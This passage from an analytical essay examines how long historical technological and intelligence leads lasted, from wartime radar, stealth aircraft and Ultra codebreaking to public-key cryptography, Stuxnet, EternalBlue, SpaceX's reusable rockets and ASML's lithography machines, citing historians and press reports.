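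The length of the British lead depends on the milestone used to measure it. Brow puts it at about nine months in 1940 and says that Germany then turned its radar into an effective defence. German radar had already helped against a daylight raid in December 1939, when it gave warning of 24 British bombers, only ten of which got home. But Germany did not combine its radar, guns and fighters under one headquarters until February 1944, more than four years after Britain had a working system.

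Leads in single devices were much shorter. In February 1943 a British bomber with a new navigation radar crashed near Rotterdam on the second mission to use it. German engineers had a copy ready for testing within six months, and by the end of the year German night fighters could home in on the British sets' signals.

Fear of being copied also made both sides withhold a weapon. In late 1941, British scientists developed Window, strips of aluminium foil that fill a radar screen with false echoes. British commanders withheld it for over a year and a half because they expected Germany to use the same trick against British radar. Germany already had its own version and had forbidden research on it for the same reason. The British became readier to use Window once they had radar sets that worked despite it. When they dropped it over Hamburg in July 1943, German gunners fired blindly. By the end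 of the year, Germany had modified about 1,500 radars so that skilled operators could tell foil from aircraft. The British had some reason to wait, since the surprise lasted only months.

Radar helped Britain keep daytime control of its own airspace when losing it might have led to invasion. That advantage was decisive for one campaign at most, and only with the help of German mistakes. It did not give Britain a way to dominate Germany.

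### Stealth aircraft

Radar had become so good by the early 1970s that it threatened to make bombers useless. In the Arab-Israeli war of 1973, Soviet-made air defences shot down many of Israel's American-made aircraft. The United States responded by looking for ways to make an aircraft nearly invisible to radar.

Aircraft are hard to hide from radar because the distance at which radar can detect them varies with the fourth root of their radar cross-section, a measure of how strongly they reflect radar waves. Halving the cross-section shortens the distance by only 16%. To cut the distance to a tenth, which was the American goal, engineers had to make the cross-section 10,000 times smaller. Most aircraft designers thought the effort was pointless.

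Lockheed, an American aircraft company, solved the problem with an aircraft made of flat panels, which reflect most radar waves away from the receiver. Its engineers needed computers to calculate the reflections and keep the awkward shape stable in flight. They also used the work of a Soviet physicist, Pyotr Ufimtsev, which American intelligence had translated in 1971. The Soviet Union thus had part of the theory first, much as Germany did with radar.

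At first the project was not very secret, because nobody knew whether it would matter. Once Lockheed won the contract for a prototype in 1976, the government hid the programme's existence. Alan Brown, one of the engineers, later explained that secrecy should also "deny an adversary the knowledge that a problem has been solved". If other countries had known how small the radar cross-section could be, they would have tried much harder. The resulting F-117 attack aircraft entered service secretly in 1983, and the government revealed it in November 1988.

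Stealth's first real test was the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and a dense network of radars and missiles. Air forces normally had to destroy such a network before attacking anything behind it. On the night of 17 January, F-117 stealth aircraft bombed Baghdad while the defences were still working. *Lessons from Stealth for Emerging Technologies* (Westwick, 2021) notes that Iraq did not shoot down a single stealth aircraft during the war. The war lasted six weeks, including a ground campaign of about 100 hours.

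According to figures that Brow takes from other historians, F-117s flew 2% of the attack sorties but hit nearly 40% of the strategic targets, such as command centres. On the first day they made up 2.5% of the force and attacked 31% of the targets. The first pair of figures implies that an F-117 sortie hit about 33 times as many strategic targets as a sortie by any other attack aircraft. This overstates the F-117's advantage, because commanders saved it for strategic targets and sent most other aircraft against Iraqi troops. The F-117 also depended on precision-guided bombs. Without them, it would still have reached Baghdad but would often have missed its targets.

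The American-led coalition clearly had a local decisive advantage in the Gulf War, but stealth was only one part of it. Iraq's score on the index of war-making capacity was less than a tenth of America's. The coalition would very probably have won without the F-117, though it would have lost more aircraft. It stopped once it had freed Kuwait, leaving Saddam Hussein in power. The United Nations had not authorised it to go further, and American leaders did not want to occupy Iraq. The occupation that began in 2003 suggests they were right to expect that controlling the country would be difficult.

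In March 1999 a Serbian missile crew shot down an F-117. The aircraft had been flying the same routes for days, and the crew seems to have learned where to aim from another sensor. Ben Rich, who had run Lockheed's stealth work, had predicted in 1994 that it might take twenty years to develop a missile that could hit the plane. The Serbs did it five years later with a Soviet missile designed in the 1960s. Brow does not think that this one loss, which was due in large part to careless planning, ended the American advantage.

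He dates that advantage from the mid-1980s to 2002, by which time he thinks China and Russia were developing layers of missiles and sensors that could keep American forces, including stealth aircraft, at a distance. His evidence for the exact year is weak. He chose 2002 because a Washington research group published its first public papers on such defences that year, but this shows when American analysts began to discuss the problem, not when the defences became good enough.

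The United States never used stealth against the Soviet Union, the rival it was meant for, so nobody knows how well it would have worked. It may still have affected the Soviet Union without a war. Westwick describes how Soviet theorists developed a theory of a revolution in warfare based on stealth and precision weapons, and saw the implications sooner than the Americans did. In 1987 the American defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, estimated that the threat from American bombers had led the Soviet Union to spend the equivalent of over $120 billion on air defences. But the first stealth bomber did not fly until 1989, so most of that spending must have been a response to older aircraft. Brow's suggestion of a direct link between stealth and the Soviet economic collapse goes well beyond this evidence.

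Other countries took a long time to build their own stealth aircraft. The Soviet Union preferred to improve its air defences. Westwick also stresses that the aircraft were hard to manufacture. The panels had to fit together with unprecedented accuracy, and the coatings that absorbed radar waves changed with temperature and humidity. Much of the necessary knowledge therefore belonged to workers on the factory floor, and a spy would have needed more than blueprints.

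When Brow wrote in 2017, China and Russia were still testing their stealth fighters, the J-20 and the T-50. China put the J-20 into service later that year and has since built it in large numbers. It showed a second stealth fighter, the J-35, in 2024. The Russian air force received its first production T-50, renamed the Su-57, in December 2020, and deliveries have been slow. The J-20 entered service about 34 years after the F-117, giving the United States a far longer lead than any in Bostrom's table. By 2017 the United States had retired the F-117 and was flying three newer stealth types.

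### Brow's comparison

Brow's study sets radar, the atomic bomb and stealth side by side to find out what makes a technological advantage last. He compares them on four variables. Political context is the pattern of rivalry between states. The second combines science, industry and resources. Security means keeping the technology secret, and systemic integration means fitting it into an organisation and a plan for using it. He draws partly on the theory that an innovation spreads according to the money and the organisational change it demands. His findings come to roughly this:

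| | Radar (Britain) | Atomic bomb (United States) | Stealth (United States) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political context | Several rival powers, unstable | Two superpowers, stable | One superpower after 1991, unstable |
| Science, industry and resources | Less than Germany | Far more than the Soviet Union | Similar to the Soviet Union, far more than Iraq |
| Secrecy | Mostly successful | Soviet spies broke it | Successful until the United States revealed the aircraft |
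| Integration | Decisive | Thorough on both sides, so no advantage | Decisive |
| Length of advantage | About 9 months | About 4 years | About 17 years |

Brow concludes that integration mattered most, followed by an unstable political context. He treats resources as an entry requirement. He ranks secrecy low because using a new weapon reveals that it is possible, and rivals then start work on a copy or a counter.

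The radar case is good evidence that integration can matter more than having the best equipment, but the table as a whole does not show that integration matters more than secrecy. Britain kept its radar system secret and integrated it well, and the United States did the same with stealth. With the atomic bomb, spies broke the secrecy and integration gave neither side an advantage. Secrecy, integration and political instability vary together, so three cases are not enough to separate their effects. Brow himself writes that secrecy lengthened Britain's advantage in radar and guaranteed America's in stealth.

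None of these three variables explains how long an advantage lasts. Radar and stealth score equally well on all three, yet radar's advantage lasted nine months and stealth's about 17 years. Brow recognises that duration depends mainly on whether the adversary can match the technology. Britain faced Germany, while the United States spent the 1990s using stealth against Iraq and Serbia because its main rival had collapsed, so much of its long lead was political luck.

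Brow also ends each advantage by a different rule. For radar he stops roughly when the battle was over, for the bomb when the rival tested one, and for stealth when rivals seemed to be finding a counter. Consistent rules give quite different lengths:

| Technology | Until a rival had an equivalent | Until a rival could get around it |
|---|---|---|
| Radar with fighter control | 53 months, from September 1939 to February 1944 | A few weeks, from the start of the main assault to the night raids |
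| Atomic bomb | 49 months | The Soviet army's threat to Western Europe partly offset it from the start |
| Stealth aircraft | About 34 years | About 17 years, on Brow's dates |

Rivals found ways to counter radar and stealth long before they could match them. The lead times in Bostrom's table run until the first successful copy, so they may greatly overstate how long a leader can exploit an invention.

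The three cases are also all famous successes, so they cannot show how often a state integrates a new technology well and gains nothing. Ross describes a failure that would have belonged in such a study. In the late nineteenth century, some French naval thinkers wanted a fleet designed for raiding British trade, but France had the wrong ships once Germany became its main enemy.

*Dreadnought* would also have been hard for Brow's theory to explain. Europe before 1914 was unstable, Britain had the shipyards, and the Admiralty easily fitted the new ship into its battle fleet. Britain's lead still lasted less than three years, and Germany had its own dreadnoughts before Britain used one in war.

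## Secret leads in cryptography and cyber weapons

Leads in codebreaking and hacking are easier to lose than a lead in stealth aircraft, because they depend on secrecy. An enemy who learns that someone is reading its messages can change its ciphers, and a software company that learns of a flaw can repair it. Iraq, by contrast, knew that the United States had stealth aircraft and still could not shoot one down. Whoever holds a secret lead has to decide, at each opportunity, whether using it is worth the risk of losing it.

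Suppose a secret source is worth 1 unit a month and has a 5% chance each month of drying up for reasons unrelated to how its owner uses it. It will last 20 months on average, so it is worth 20 units. An operation with a 10% chance of revealing the source then has an expected loss of 0.1 × 20 = 2 units, and is worthwhile only if it gains more than that. A good cover story might cut the risk to 1% and the expected loss to 0.2 units. The expected loss is also 0.2 units without a cover story if the source has a 50% chance of drying up each month, because it is then worth only 2 units. So the owner should be more careful with a source that is likely to last.

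### Bletchley Park

Bletchley Park, the headquarters of British codebreaking in the Second World War, grew from about 120 staff in 1939 to about 7,000 in early 1944. They read messages that German forces had enciphered with the Enigma machine, whose settings changed every midnight, and later some harder ciphers that the German high command used. The Allies called the results Ultra. In his talk *The Influence of ULTRA in the Second World War*, Hinsley (1993), a historian who had worked at Bletchley Park, described the German belief that these ciphers were unbreakable as "almost right". If the Germans had confirmed that the ciphers were broken, they could have made them safe again, though not easily.

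In November 1941 the British sank two convoys taking fuel and supplies to General Erwin Rommel's army in North Africa, having learned their exact routes and timings from deciphered messages. Prime Minister Winston Churchill then worried that a naval signal from Malta containing convoy details might reveal the source. According to the International Churchill Society (2013), Stewart Menzies, the head of the Secret Intelligence Service, reassured him that the signal was based on an aircraft sighting, which "quite naturally corresponded with our Most Secret information".

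Before the British attacked any supply ship in the Mediterranean, an aircraft or submarine had to sight it and send a signal that the enemy could intercept. Commanders put the aircraft or submarine in the right place without telling its crew why. Hinsley says the Germans and Italians concluded that Britain had 400 submarines there, when it had 25, and a huge reconnaissance force on Malta, when it had three aeroplanes.

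Under this procedure, the British had to give up some targets. *Enigma cipher machine*, from Teaching History with 100 Objects, notes that they left intelligence unused when they could not arrange a cover story in time. Historians now generally reject the popular story that the British sacrificed Coventry to German bombers in 1940 to protect Ultra.

In the Atlantic, the British used Ultra mainly to steer convoys away from German submarines, or U-boats. An earlier Hinsley lecture, also called *The influence of ULTRA in the Second World War* (1992), reports that U-boats sank 282,000 tons of shipping a month in the four months to June 1941, when Bletchley broke the naval Enigma, and 120,000 tons a month in the rest of the year. No staged sighting could explain why a growing number of U-boats were finding fewer convoys. So the British spread rumours of a radar that could detect a submerged U-boat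 from hundreds of miles away, and a German inquiry blamed the radar.

Even so, the U-boats began using an Enigma with a fourth wheel in February 1942, and British codebreakers at Bletchley could not read their messages again until December.

In 1943 the Allies disagreed about how freely to use Ultra. The American navy wanted to hunt the ten large submarines that refuelled other U-boats at sea. The refuelling took place far beyond the range of land-based aircraft, so the Germans might wonder how American aircraft carriers kept finding the submarines. HistoryNet quotes an exchange from April 1943 between the heads of the British and American navies. "We should not risk what is so valuable to us," wrote Admiral Dudley Pound. Admiral Ernest King replied, "We are not deriving fullest value from it."

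King went ahead, and in March 1944 Pound's successor, Andrew Cunningham, asked him to stop attacking refuelling points. King refused, arguing that a sudden pause would look even more suspicious. By mid-June the Allies had destroyed the last of the tankers, and the Germans still trusted Enigma.

The success of King's gamble does not show that it was a good one. He had less to gain in 1944 than in 1943, because the U-boats had already lost the main battle in the Atlantic. He also had more to lose, because Cunningham's request came less than three months before the Normandy landings, when Ultra was helping the Allies locate nearly all of the 58 German divisions in western Europe.

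Hinsley estimated that Ultra shortened the war in Europe by two to four years, but he thought the Soviet Union, the United States and Britain would have beaten Germany without it. His estimate depends on a chain of assumptions, including that the Allies could not have landed in Normandy before 1946, and it leaves out the atomic bomb, which he conceded the Allies might have dropped on Germany. Good intelligence also did not guarantee victory in battle. In May 1941 the defenders of Crete lost the island despite having full details of the German plan. Ultra gave a large advantage to a coalition that was already stronger, and it probably gave that coalition a local decisive advantage in the Atlantic in late 1941.

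### Public-key cryptography

Codebreaking loses its value when the victim finds out, but a better encryption method can be more useful when everybody knows about it. The British government still kept one such method secret for more than twenty years.

With older ciphers, two people had to share a secret key before they could exchange secret messages, and armed forces spent a great deal on delivering keys. Public-key cryptography removes this need. It works as if the recipient gave out open padlocks and kept the only key to them, so that anyone can lock a message in a box but only the recipient can open it.

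James Ellis, a cryptographer at GCHQ, the successor to Bletchley Park, proved in 1970 that such a system was possible, but he did not know enough mathematics to find a practical version. In 1973 a colleague described the idea to Clifford Cocks, a recent graduate who had been at the agency for about six weeks. Cocks solved the problem in half an hour, using the fact that two large prime numbers are easy to multiply but very hard to recover from their product.

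In a small example of his method, the recipient chooses the primes 5 and 7 and announces only their product, 35. To send the number 12, the sender multiplies 35 twelves together, divides the result by 35 and sends the remainder, 3. The recipient uses the two primes to work out two decoding powers, 5 and 3. The fifth power of 3 is 243, which leaves 5 when divided by 7. The third power of 3 is 27, which leaves 2 when divided by 5. The only number below 35 that leaves both remainders is 12. An eavesdropper who could split 35 into 5 and 7 could decode the message the same way, so real systems use primes hundreds of digits long.

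Malcolm Williamson, a school friend of Cocks who had also joined GCHQ, found a way for two people to create a shared key by exchanging numbers in public. Academics in the United States then discovered all of this independently. The dates below come from the papers Ellis lists in *The history of Non-Secret Encryption*, written in 1987.

| Discovery | Paper inside GCHQ | Public paper | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
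| The general idea | Ellis, January 1970 | Diffie and Hellman, June 1976 | 77 months |
| Encryption with two primes, now called RSA | Cocks, November 1973 | Rivest, Shamir and Adleman, April 1977 | 41 months |
| Creating a shared key in public | Williamson, August 1976 | Diffie and Hellman, November 1976 | 3 months |

The last gap is too short, because Williamson had the idea long before he wrote it up.

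GCHQ did very little with its lead. Cocks told the mathematics magazine Chalkdust (*In conversation with Clifford Cocks*) that the agency studied his method seriously and decided, correctly at the time, that it was too expensive. The purpose was to save money on delivering keys, but the method would have needed special hardware and would still have been very slow.

The inventors were also unsure that it was safe. In *Thoughts on Cheaper Non-Secret Encryption*, Williamson (1976) wrote that he had "come to doubt the whole theory" because he could not prove his method secure, though he added that nobody could prove this for ordinary ciphers either. Ellis reported in a December 1977 note, quoted by a user of Cryptography Stack Exchange, that GCHQ was only then considering applications. Many people there feared spoofing, in which an impostor hands out public keys in someone else's name.

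Secrecy made these problems harder to solve. Singh (1999) points out in *The Alternative History of Public-Key Cryptography* that government researchers could read the academic literature, while academics could not read theirs. This matches Kokotajlo's model, where the project with secret ideas has the most to work with. But GCHQ had only a few people on the problem and few uses for a solution. Companies and universities had many more people and uses, and they turned the idea into products as computers got faster. In 1996 the company that sold RSA was bought for $200 million. This supports Christiano's argument that a small group with a better technology will usually develop it more slowly than everyone else combined.

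GCHQ did not patent the methods, partly because a patent would have revealed them. When Diffie and Hellman applied for a patent in 1976, Williamson wanted to block it by making GCHQ's work public, but his managers overruled him. Diffie heard a rumour about the British work and visited Ellis in 1982. Ellis would say only, "You people did much more with it than we did."

Managers considered an announcement in 1984 but, according to Singh, dropped the plan after a retired intelligence officer's memoirs, *Spycatcher*, embarrassed the government. They published the story in December 1997, a few weeks after Ellis died. The agency said, in an explanation that Gutmann (1997) passed on to a mailing list, that it was now responsible for protecting communications across the whole British government and wanted to be more open. Cocks was also about to give a public talk on the subject, and people would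 have asked about his earlier work.

### Differential cryptanalysis

Another discovery kept American cryptographers ahead of academics for longer than GCHQ had been, and they made better use of their lead. Around 1974 a team at IBM designed a cipher that became the Data Encryption Standard, or DES, in 1977. The team knew of a powerful attack on such ciphers that academics later called differential cryptanalysis.

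The attacker enciphers two messages that differ in a known way, using a machine that contains the secret key. DES adds the same key to both messages by a kind of addition, so the difference between them does not change, just as (a + k) − (b + k) = a − b whatever k is. The cipher then passes the results through tables that scramble them. Any real table turns a given difference into some new differences more often than others. In one DES table, a certain difference between inputs leads to one particular difference between outputs in 8 out of 32 cases, when an even spread would give 2. With enough pairs of messages, the attacker can use these biases to work out the key.

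IBM's designers chose tables that kept the biases small, so the best version of the attack on DES needs about 160 trillion messages chosen by the attacker, which makes it impractical. But the designers did not explain their choices. Coppersmith (1994), a member of the team, says in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* that after discussions with the National Security Agency (NSA), the American counterpart of GCHQ, they kept quiet to protect the country's "competitive advantage" in cryptography. According to SolarSPELL, a digital library, the journalist Steven Levy found that the NSA had asked them to keep quiet.

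Academics first published the attack, known as differential cryptanalysis, in 1990, about 16 years after IBM and the NSA learned of it. *Differential Cryptanalysis of the Data Encryption Standard*, by the Israeli cryptographers Biham and Shamir, showed that it worked against many ciphers. FEAL, a cipher from the Japanese telephone company NTT, was one of the first to be broken by methods of this kind, because its designers had not known to defend against them. Secrecy therefore left other countries building weaker ciphers than they realised. It is not publicly known whether the NSA read anyone's messages as a result, so the value of its lead is hard to judge.

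The secret did strengthen DES, and this use of it revealed almost nothing because, unlike sinking a convoy, it caused no loss that would alert an enemy. Outsiders had to discover the attack themselves before they could see that DES resisted it unusually well. But because IBM would not explain its tables, many people suspected that the NSA had hidden a weakness in them. Coppersmith wrote his article partly to show that the tables contained hidden strengths instead.

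### Stuxnet

A cyber weapon is usually easier to notice than codebreaking, because it is meant to break something. Stuxnet, a computer worm that became publicly known in 2010, damaged the centrifuges Iran used to enrich uranium at Natanz. It was probably the work of the United States and Israel. The plant's control systems were not connected to the internet, so someone must have brought the worm in on a removable drive, perhaps unknowingly.

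The attackers tried to make the damage look like the result of unreliable equipment. In a passage that Schneier quotes in *More on Stuxnet*, Ralph Langner, an expert on industrial control systems, estimated that well over half of Stuxnet's development cost went into hiding the attack. Like the staged sightings in the Mediterranean, this disguise probably let the attackers use their lead for longer but limited the damage they could do at any one time.

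The usual estimate is that Stuxnet damaged about 1,000 centrifuges. It comes from the Institute for Science and International Security's *Did Stuxnet take out 1000 centrifuges at the Natanz enrichment plant* (December 2010). Iran's president and the head of its nuclear programme both had reason to play down the attack. The president admitted damage to a limited number of centrifuges, while the programme's head said the virus had been stopped before it could harm any equipment.

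The same institute later concluded that Stuxnet had delayed the centrifuge programme in 2010. Iran shut down many groups of centrifuges for months, probably to limit the damage. But the institute added, in a passage quoted by the Iran Times, that the worm "did not stop it or even delay the continued buildup" of low-enriched uranium. The political scientist Jon Lindsay, quoted by the Cato Institute, also thought that Stuxnet caused a temporary slowdown at best.

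Barzashka (2013) argues in *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?* that the evidence of damage from Stuxnet is circumstantial and that the worm may even have helped Iran. According to Physics Today's summary of her argument, *Stuxnet may have helped more than harmed Iran's nuclear program* (2013), the attack exposed weaknesses that Iran might not otherwise have found, and the number of centrifuges rose afterwards.

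Iran's stock of low-enriched uranium also grew almost tenfold, from 839 kg in 2008 to 8,271 kg in 2013. Both increases might have been larger without the Stuxnet worm, so it may have delayed the programme, but it did not cripple it. The evidence clearly supports at most a delay of some months at one plant. Once Iran knew about the worm, the attackers could not expect the same method to work again.

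### EternalBlue

EternalBlue was an NSA hacking tool that exploited a flaw in Microsoft Windows. Former employees describe it in *NSA never intended for its hacking tool to get out*, a May 2017 Washington Post report in the Daily Herald, and one compares using it to "fishing with dynamite". The agency used it for more than five years. Early on, a senior supervisor had to approve each target because the tool tended to crash the computers it attacked.

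The NSA had an option that Bletchley Park lacked. It could tell Microsoft about the flaw, which would end its own access but protect everyone who installed the repair, including the American government. Some officials discussed doing so. One former employee said that if a target had discovered the tool and used it against the United States, the whole Defense Department would have been vulnerable. Losing a secret software flaw therefore carries a risk missing from the earlier calculation, because the owner may be attacked through the flaw as well as losing the benefit of it.

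The agency says it reports most of the flaws it finds. Schneier, in *WannaCry and Vulnerabilities*, quotes its director's figure of 91 percent. This figure is a poor guide to the danger of the other 9 percent, because the agency has the most reason to keep the most useful flaws. Richard Ledgett, a former deputy director, said that disclosing every flaw would be "unilateral disarmament".

A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing stolen NSA tools in August 2016. The NSA eventually warned Microsoft, which released a patch in March 2017. On 14 April the group published EternalBlue, one of the stolen tools. On 12 May criminals used it to spread WannaCry, a program that locked the data on hundreds of thousands of computers and demanded a ransom. It reached at least 150 countries, according to Fortune's *The Wannacry Cyber Attack Puts NSA Hacking Back Into Focus* (2017), and disrupted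 British hospitals and the Russian interior ministry. On 27 June other attackers used EternalBlue in the NotPetya cyberattack. The patch was available before both attacks, but many computer owners had not installed it.

The Shadow Brokers released a working tool that even a novice could use within weeks, whereas the Soviet Union needed four years and enormous factories to turn stolen atomic secrets into a bomb. Wikipedia cites a report that a Chinese hacking group was already using the exploit in March 2016, more than a year before the leak. If so, the group may have found the flaw itself or copied the tool after the NSA used it on a target. The NSA would then have lost its monopoly without knowing it, and would have kept the flaw secret on the false assumption that no one else was exploiting it.

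### Rediscovery and the secrets nobody hears about

A secret can end without a leak if someone else makes the same discovery. Academics needed about three and a half years to reinvent Cocks's method and 16 years to publish differential cryptanalysis. Software flaws can also stay hidden for years. In *Zero-Day Vulnerabilities against Windows in the NSA Tools Released by the Shadow Brokers*, Schneier (2017) looked at five serious Windows flaws that were still unrepaired when someone stole the NSA's tools, probably in 2012 or 2013. Outsiders found one of them by 2014. Microsoft repaired the other four, including the one behind EternalBlue, only after the NSA reported them in 2017.

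Schneier concludes that nobody discovered those four independently, but the evidence shows only that nobody reported them or got caught using them. Another intelligence agency that found the same flaw would also have kept quiet, so the true rate of rediscovery could be higher than one in five. AI systems that search for software flaws are likely to raise it.

Historical cases have the opposite bias. Ellis wrote that cryptographers normally reveal a secret only once there is clearly nothing more to gain from keeping it. GCHQ published its work on public-key cryptography 20 years after academics had made the technique common knowledge. Suppose intelligence agencies have made 100 secret discoveries and outsiders have repeated 40 of them. If the agencies admit to all 40 but to only 5 of the other 60, a historian who knows of only those 45 will conclude that outsiders rediscovered 89% of the agencies'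 secrets, when the true figure is 40%.

Even the earliest known date for a discovery may be wrong. Times Higher Education's *Going to war over prime numbers* reports that Bobby Inman, a former NSA director, claimed his agency had found public-key methods before GCHQ did. Without documents, historians can neither confirm nor rule out his claim.

Secrecy also distorts explanations of well-known events. The British government kept Ultra secret for about thirty years, until the 1970s. During that time, histories of the war left out the main cause of the U-boats' defeat in late 1941, because historians either did not know about Ultra or could not write about it.

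A state that used a secret lead to take over the world could perhaps hide its method, but other people would notice the takeover. We can therefore be confident that nobody has used a decisive strategic advantage in this way. We can be less sure that nobody has ever had one and chosen not to use it. Rivals may notice the factories, crews and test sites that a secret arsenal needs, but a mathematical discovery may need only one person working for half an hour.

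## Reusable rockets and chip-making machines

SpaceX and ASML have each held a lead of about ten years. Anyone can watch a SpaceX rocket land, and ASML explains on its website how its best machines work, but rivals have found both very hard to copy. Governments also depend on what the two companies sell, so these are good cases for comparing what a company and a state can each do with a long lead.

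### SpaceX's lead

The first stage of a rocket, or booster, is the large lower part, which separates after a few minutes. For most of the space age it fell into the sea or onto empty land, and the next launch needed a new one. NASA reused its space shuttles from 1981, but the work between flights was so slow and expensive that reuse saved little money. SpaceX, an American company that Elon Musk founded in 2002, was the first to land the booster of an orbital rocket upright and the first to fly one again. Blue Origin, owned by Amazon founder Jeff Bezos, came second.

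| Milestone for an orbital booster | SpaceX | Blue Origin | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| First controlled recovery | December 2015 | November 2025 | July 2026 |
| First reflight | March 2017 | April 2026 | Planned for late 2026 |

SpaceX achieved its first recovery 119 months before Blue Origin and 127 months before China. Varma (2026), in *China achieves first controlled recovery of reusable rocket booster after SpaceX*, reports that two other Chinese rockets tried to land in December 2025 and failed. The Long March 10B succeeded on its first flight, landing in a net on a platform at sea. China plans to fly the booster again by the end of the year, according to *Making history! China lands rocket during an orbital launch for 1st time* (Wall, 2026). Billings (2026), in *China's long march to reusable rocketry hits another milestone*, saw the successful first attempt as a sign that China could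 surpass its Western competitors in at least one respect.

Which company came first again depends on the milestone. Blue Origin landed New Shepard, a smaller rocket that reaches space but not orbit, in November 2015, a month before SpaceX first landed an orbital booster. An orbital booster is much harder to recover because it is travelling far faster when it separates, and most of the money is in orbital launches, so SpaceX's date is more useful.

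Ten years is twice the longest lead in Bostrom's table. But for most of that time SpaceX did not launch more often than China, as these numbers of orbital launch attempts show:

| Year | SpaceX | China |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 7 | 19 |
| 2017 | 18 | 18 |
| 2019 | 13 | 34 |
| 2022 | 61 | 64 |
| 2024 | 134 | 68 |
| 2025 | 165 | About 90 |

SpaceX pulled clearly ahead only in 2023, more than seven years after its first rocket landing, but its lead then became very large. By most estimates, it carried more than 80% of the mass sent into orbit in 2024. At the end of 2025, about 9,000 of the world's roughly 14,000 working satellites belonged to Starlink, SpaceX's internet service. The two Chinese networks meant to rival Starlink had fewer than 300 combined.

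These shares partly reflect SpaceX's own demand for launches. About two-thirds of its launches in 2024 carried its own Starlink satellites. Without those launches, it would have launched about 45 times, less often than China. Starlink is still a real capability, since nobody else could have afforded to put up thousands of satellites so quickly.

Starlink also made reuse worthwhile by giving SpaceX more launches. Suppose a booster costs $40 million to build and $4 million to prepare for each further flight. It costs $22 million a flight if it flies twice, and less than $6 million a flight if it flies twenty times. A company with few launches therefore gains much less from reuse. Alain Charmeau, then head of the European rocket maker ArianeGroup, told *Der Spiegel* in 2018 that with ten guaranteed launches a year and a rocket that could fly ten times, his factory would build one rocket a year.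 So SpaceX led partly because its rivals saw little reason to follow, whereas the superpowers in Bostrom's races were trying hard to catch up.

Blue Origin was still far behind SpaceX in capability after matching its first landing. By the time Blue Origin recovered a New Glenn first stage, SpaceX had already made 532 successful landings (Wicho, *Blue Origin consigue recuperar la primera etapa de su cohete New Glenn*, 2025). On 28 May 2026 a New Glenn exploded in a ground test and damaged the company's only working launch pad for the rocket (Tech Times, *Blue Origin Targets New Glenn Return in 2026*, 2026). By November the company was aiming to fly again in January 2027 (EconoTimes, *Blue Origin Targets January 2027 for Next New Glenn Flight, Reuters Reports*, 2026).

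### Starlink in Ukraine

Starlink became a military asset when Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. SpaceX switched on the service there within hours of a public request from a Ukrainian minister. Ukrainian forces soon relied on it to direct artillery and drones, but SpaceX controlled where it worked.

Accounts of the best-known restriction differ. In September 2022 Ukraine sent naval drones packed with explosives towards the Russian fleet at Sevastopol, in Crimea, but the drones lost their connection. Walter Isaacson's 2023 biography of Musk originally said that Musk had secretly told engineers to turn off coverage near the Crimean coast. Musk replied that coverage there had never been on, and that he had refused an emergency request to turn it on because doing so would have made SpaceX complicit in a major act of war. Isaacson then accepted Musk's account. Musk also said that American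 sanctions barred SpaceX from serving Crimea without the US government's approval.

In July 2025 Reuters reported a more serious case. Its sources said that in late September 2022 Musk ordered engineers to cut Starlink coverage in parts of southern Ukraine that Ukrainian troops were trying to retake, and that an attempt to encircle Russian forces at the town of Beryslav stalled as a result. SpaceX called the report inaccurate. If the report is right, a company cut off an army's service during an attack, which is a much stronger use of power than declining to extend a service. SpaceX's president, Gwynne Shotwell, publicly acknowledged another restriction in February 2023, when she said the company had taken steps to limit Ukraine's use of Starlink for controlling drones.

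Musk influenced how Ukraine fought but not what its government wanted. In October 2022 he proposed peace terms under which Russia would keep Crimea. Ukrainian officials angrily rejected them, and Ukraine kept using Starlink. Ukrainian naval drones attacked Sevastopol at the end of that month, and within about a year Russia had moved much of its fleet to a safer port.

Governments have since become more involved. In June 2023 the Pentagon announced a contract to buy Starlink service for Ukraine, which gave the Pentagon some say over the terms. In February 2025 Reuters reported that American negotiators had raised the possibility of cutting off Ukraine's Starlink access while pressing it to sign a minerals deal. Musk denied this too. If the report was accurate, the American government was using SpaceX's advantage as if it were its own. A year later SpaceX worked with the Ukrainian government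 to block terminals that Russian forces were using without permission.

### How ASML came to be alone

ASML, a Dutch company, makes lithography machines, which print circuits by projecting a pattern of light onto a silicon wafer with a light-sensitive coating. Smaller features let a chipmaker fit more transistors on a chip. ASML's *Strategic report*, part of its annual report for 2025, gives the formula for the smallest feature that a machine can print:

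smallest feature = k₁ × λ / NA,

where λ is the wavelength of the light, NA (numerical aperture) describes how well the optics gather and focus it, and k₁ covers other improvements in optics and process. If k₁ is 0.3, the main types of machine compare as follows.

| Machine | Wavelength | NA | Smallest feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ultraviolet (DUV), with water under the lens | 193 nm | 1.35 | 43 nm |
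| Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) | 13.5 nm | 0.33 | 12 nm |
| Newest EUV | 13.5 nm | 0.55 | 7 nm |

A chipmaker can get finer patterns from a DUV machine by exposing the same layer several times, but every extra exposure adds cost and another chance of error.

EUV light is very difficult to make and handle. As ASML explains, the machine shoots tiny drops of molten tin at 70 metres per second. A weak laser pulse flattens each drop into a pancake, and a stronger pulse turns it into a plasma that is far hotter than the surface of the sun and gives off EUV light. The latest machines do this 60,000 times a second. Almost every material absorbs the light, including air and glass, so it has to travel through a vacuum and bounce off mirrors with more than a hundred precisely made layers.

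According to ASML's *EUV lithography systems*, the company spent more than €6 billion on EUV research over 17 years. It also bought Cymer, an American maker of light sources. Three of its biggest customers, Intel, TSMC and Samsung, helped pay for the research in return for shares. ASML built its first working prototype in 2001, but chips made with its EUV machines did not reach the market until 2019. The Japanese companies Nikon and Canon gave up on EUV but still compete with ASML in DUV machines.

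A second supplier would have had to spend similar sums for a share of a very small market. ASML sold 327 lithography machines of all types in 2025, and its two largest customers accounted for 38% of its sales. Grossman and Shapiro's model of a patent race fits this case well, because second place was worth so little that the followers dropped out.

### Who can tell ASML what to do

ASML depends on other companies almost as much as its customers depend on ASML. It has about 5,100 suppliers. The German company TRUMPF makes the lasers that hit the tin. ASML's *Lenses and mirrors* states that all the optics in its machines since the late 1980s have come from another German company, ZEISS. If ZEISS could not keep up production, ASML "would be materially unable to conduct its business", according to its annual report as quoted by longform.social. ZEISS could not easily exploit this dependence,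 because it has no other buyer for EUV mirrors on the same scale.

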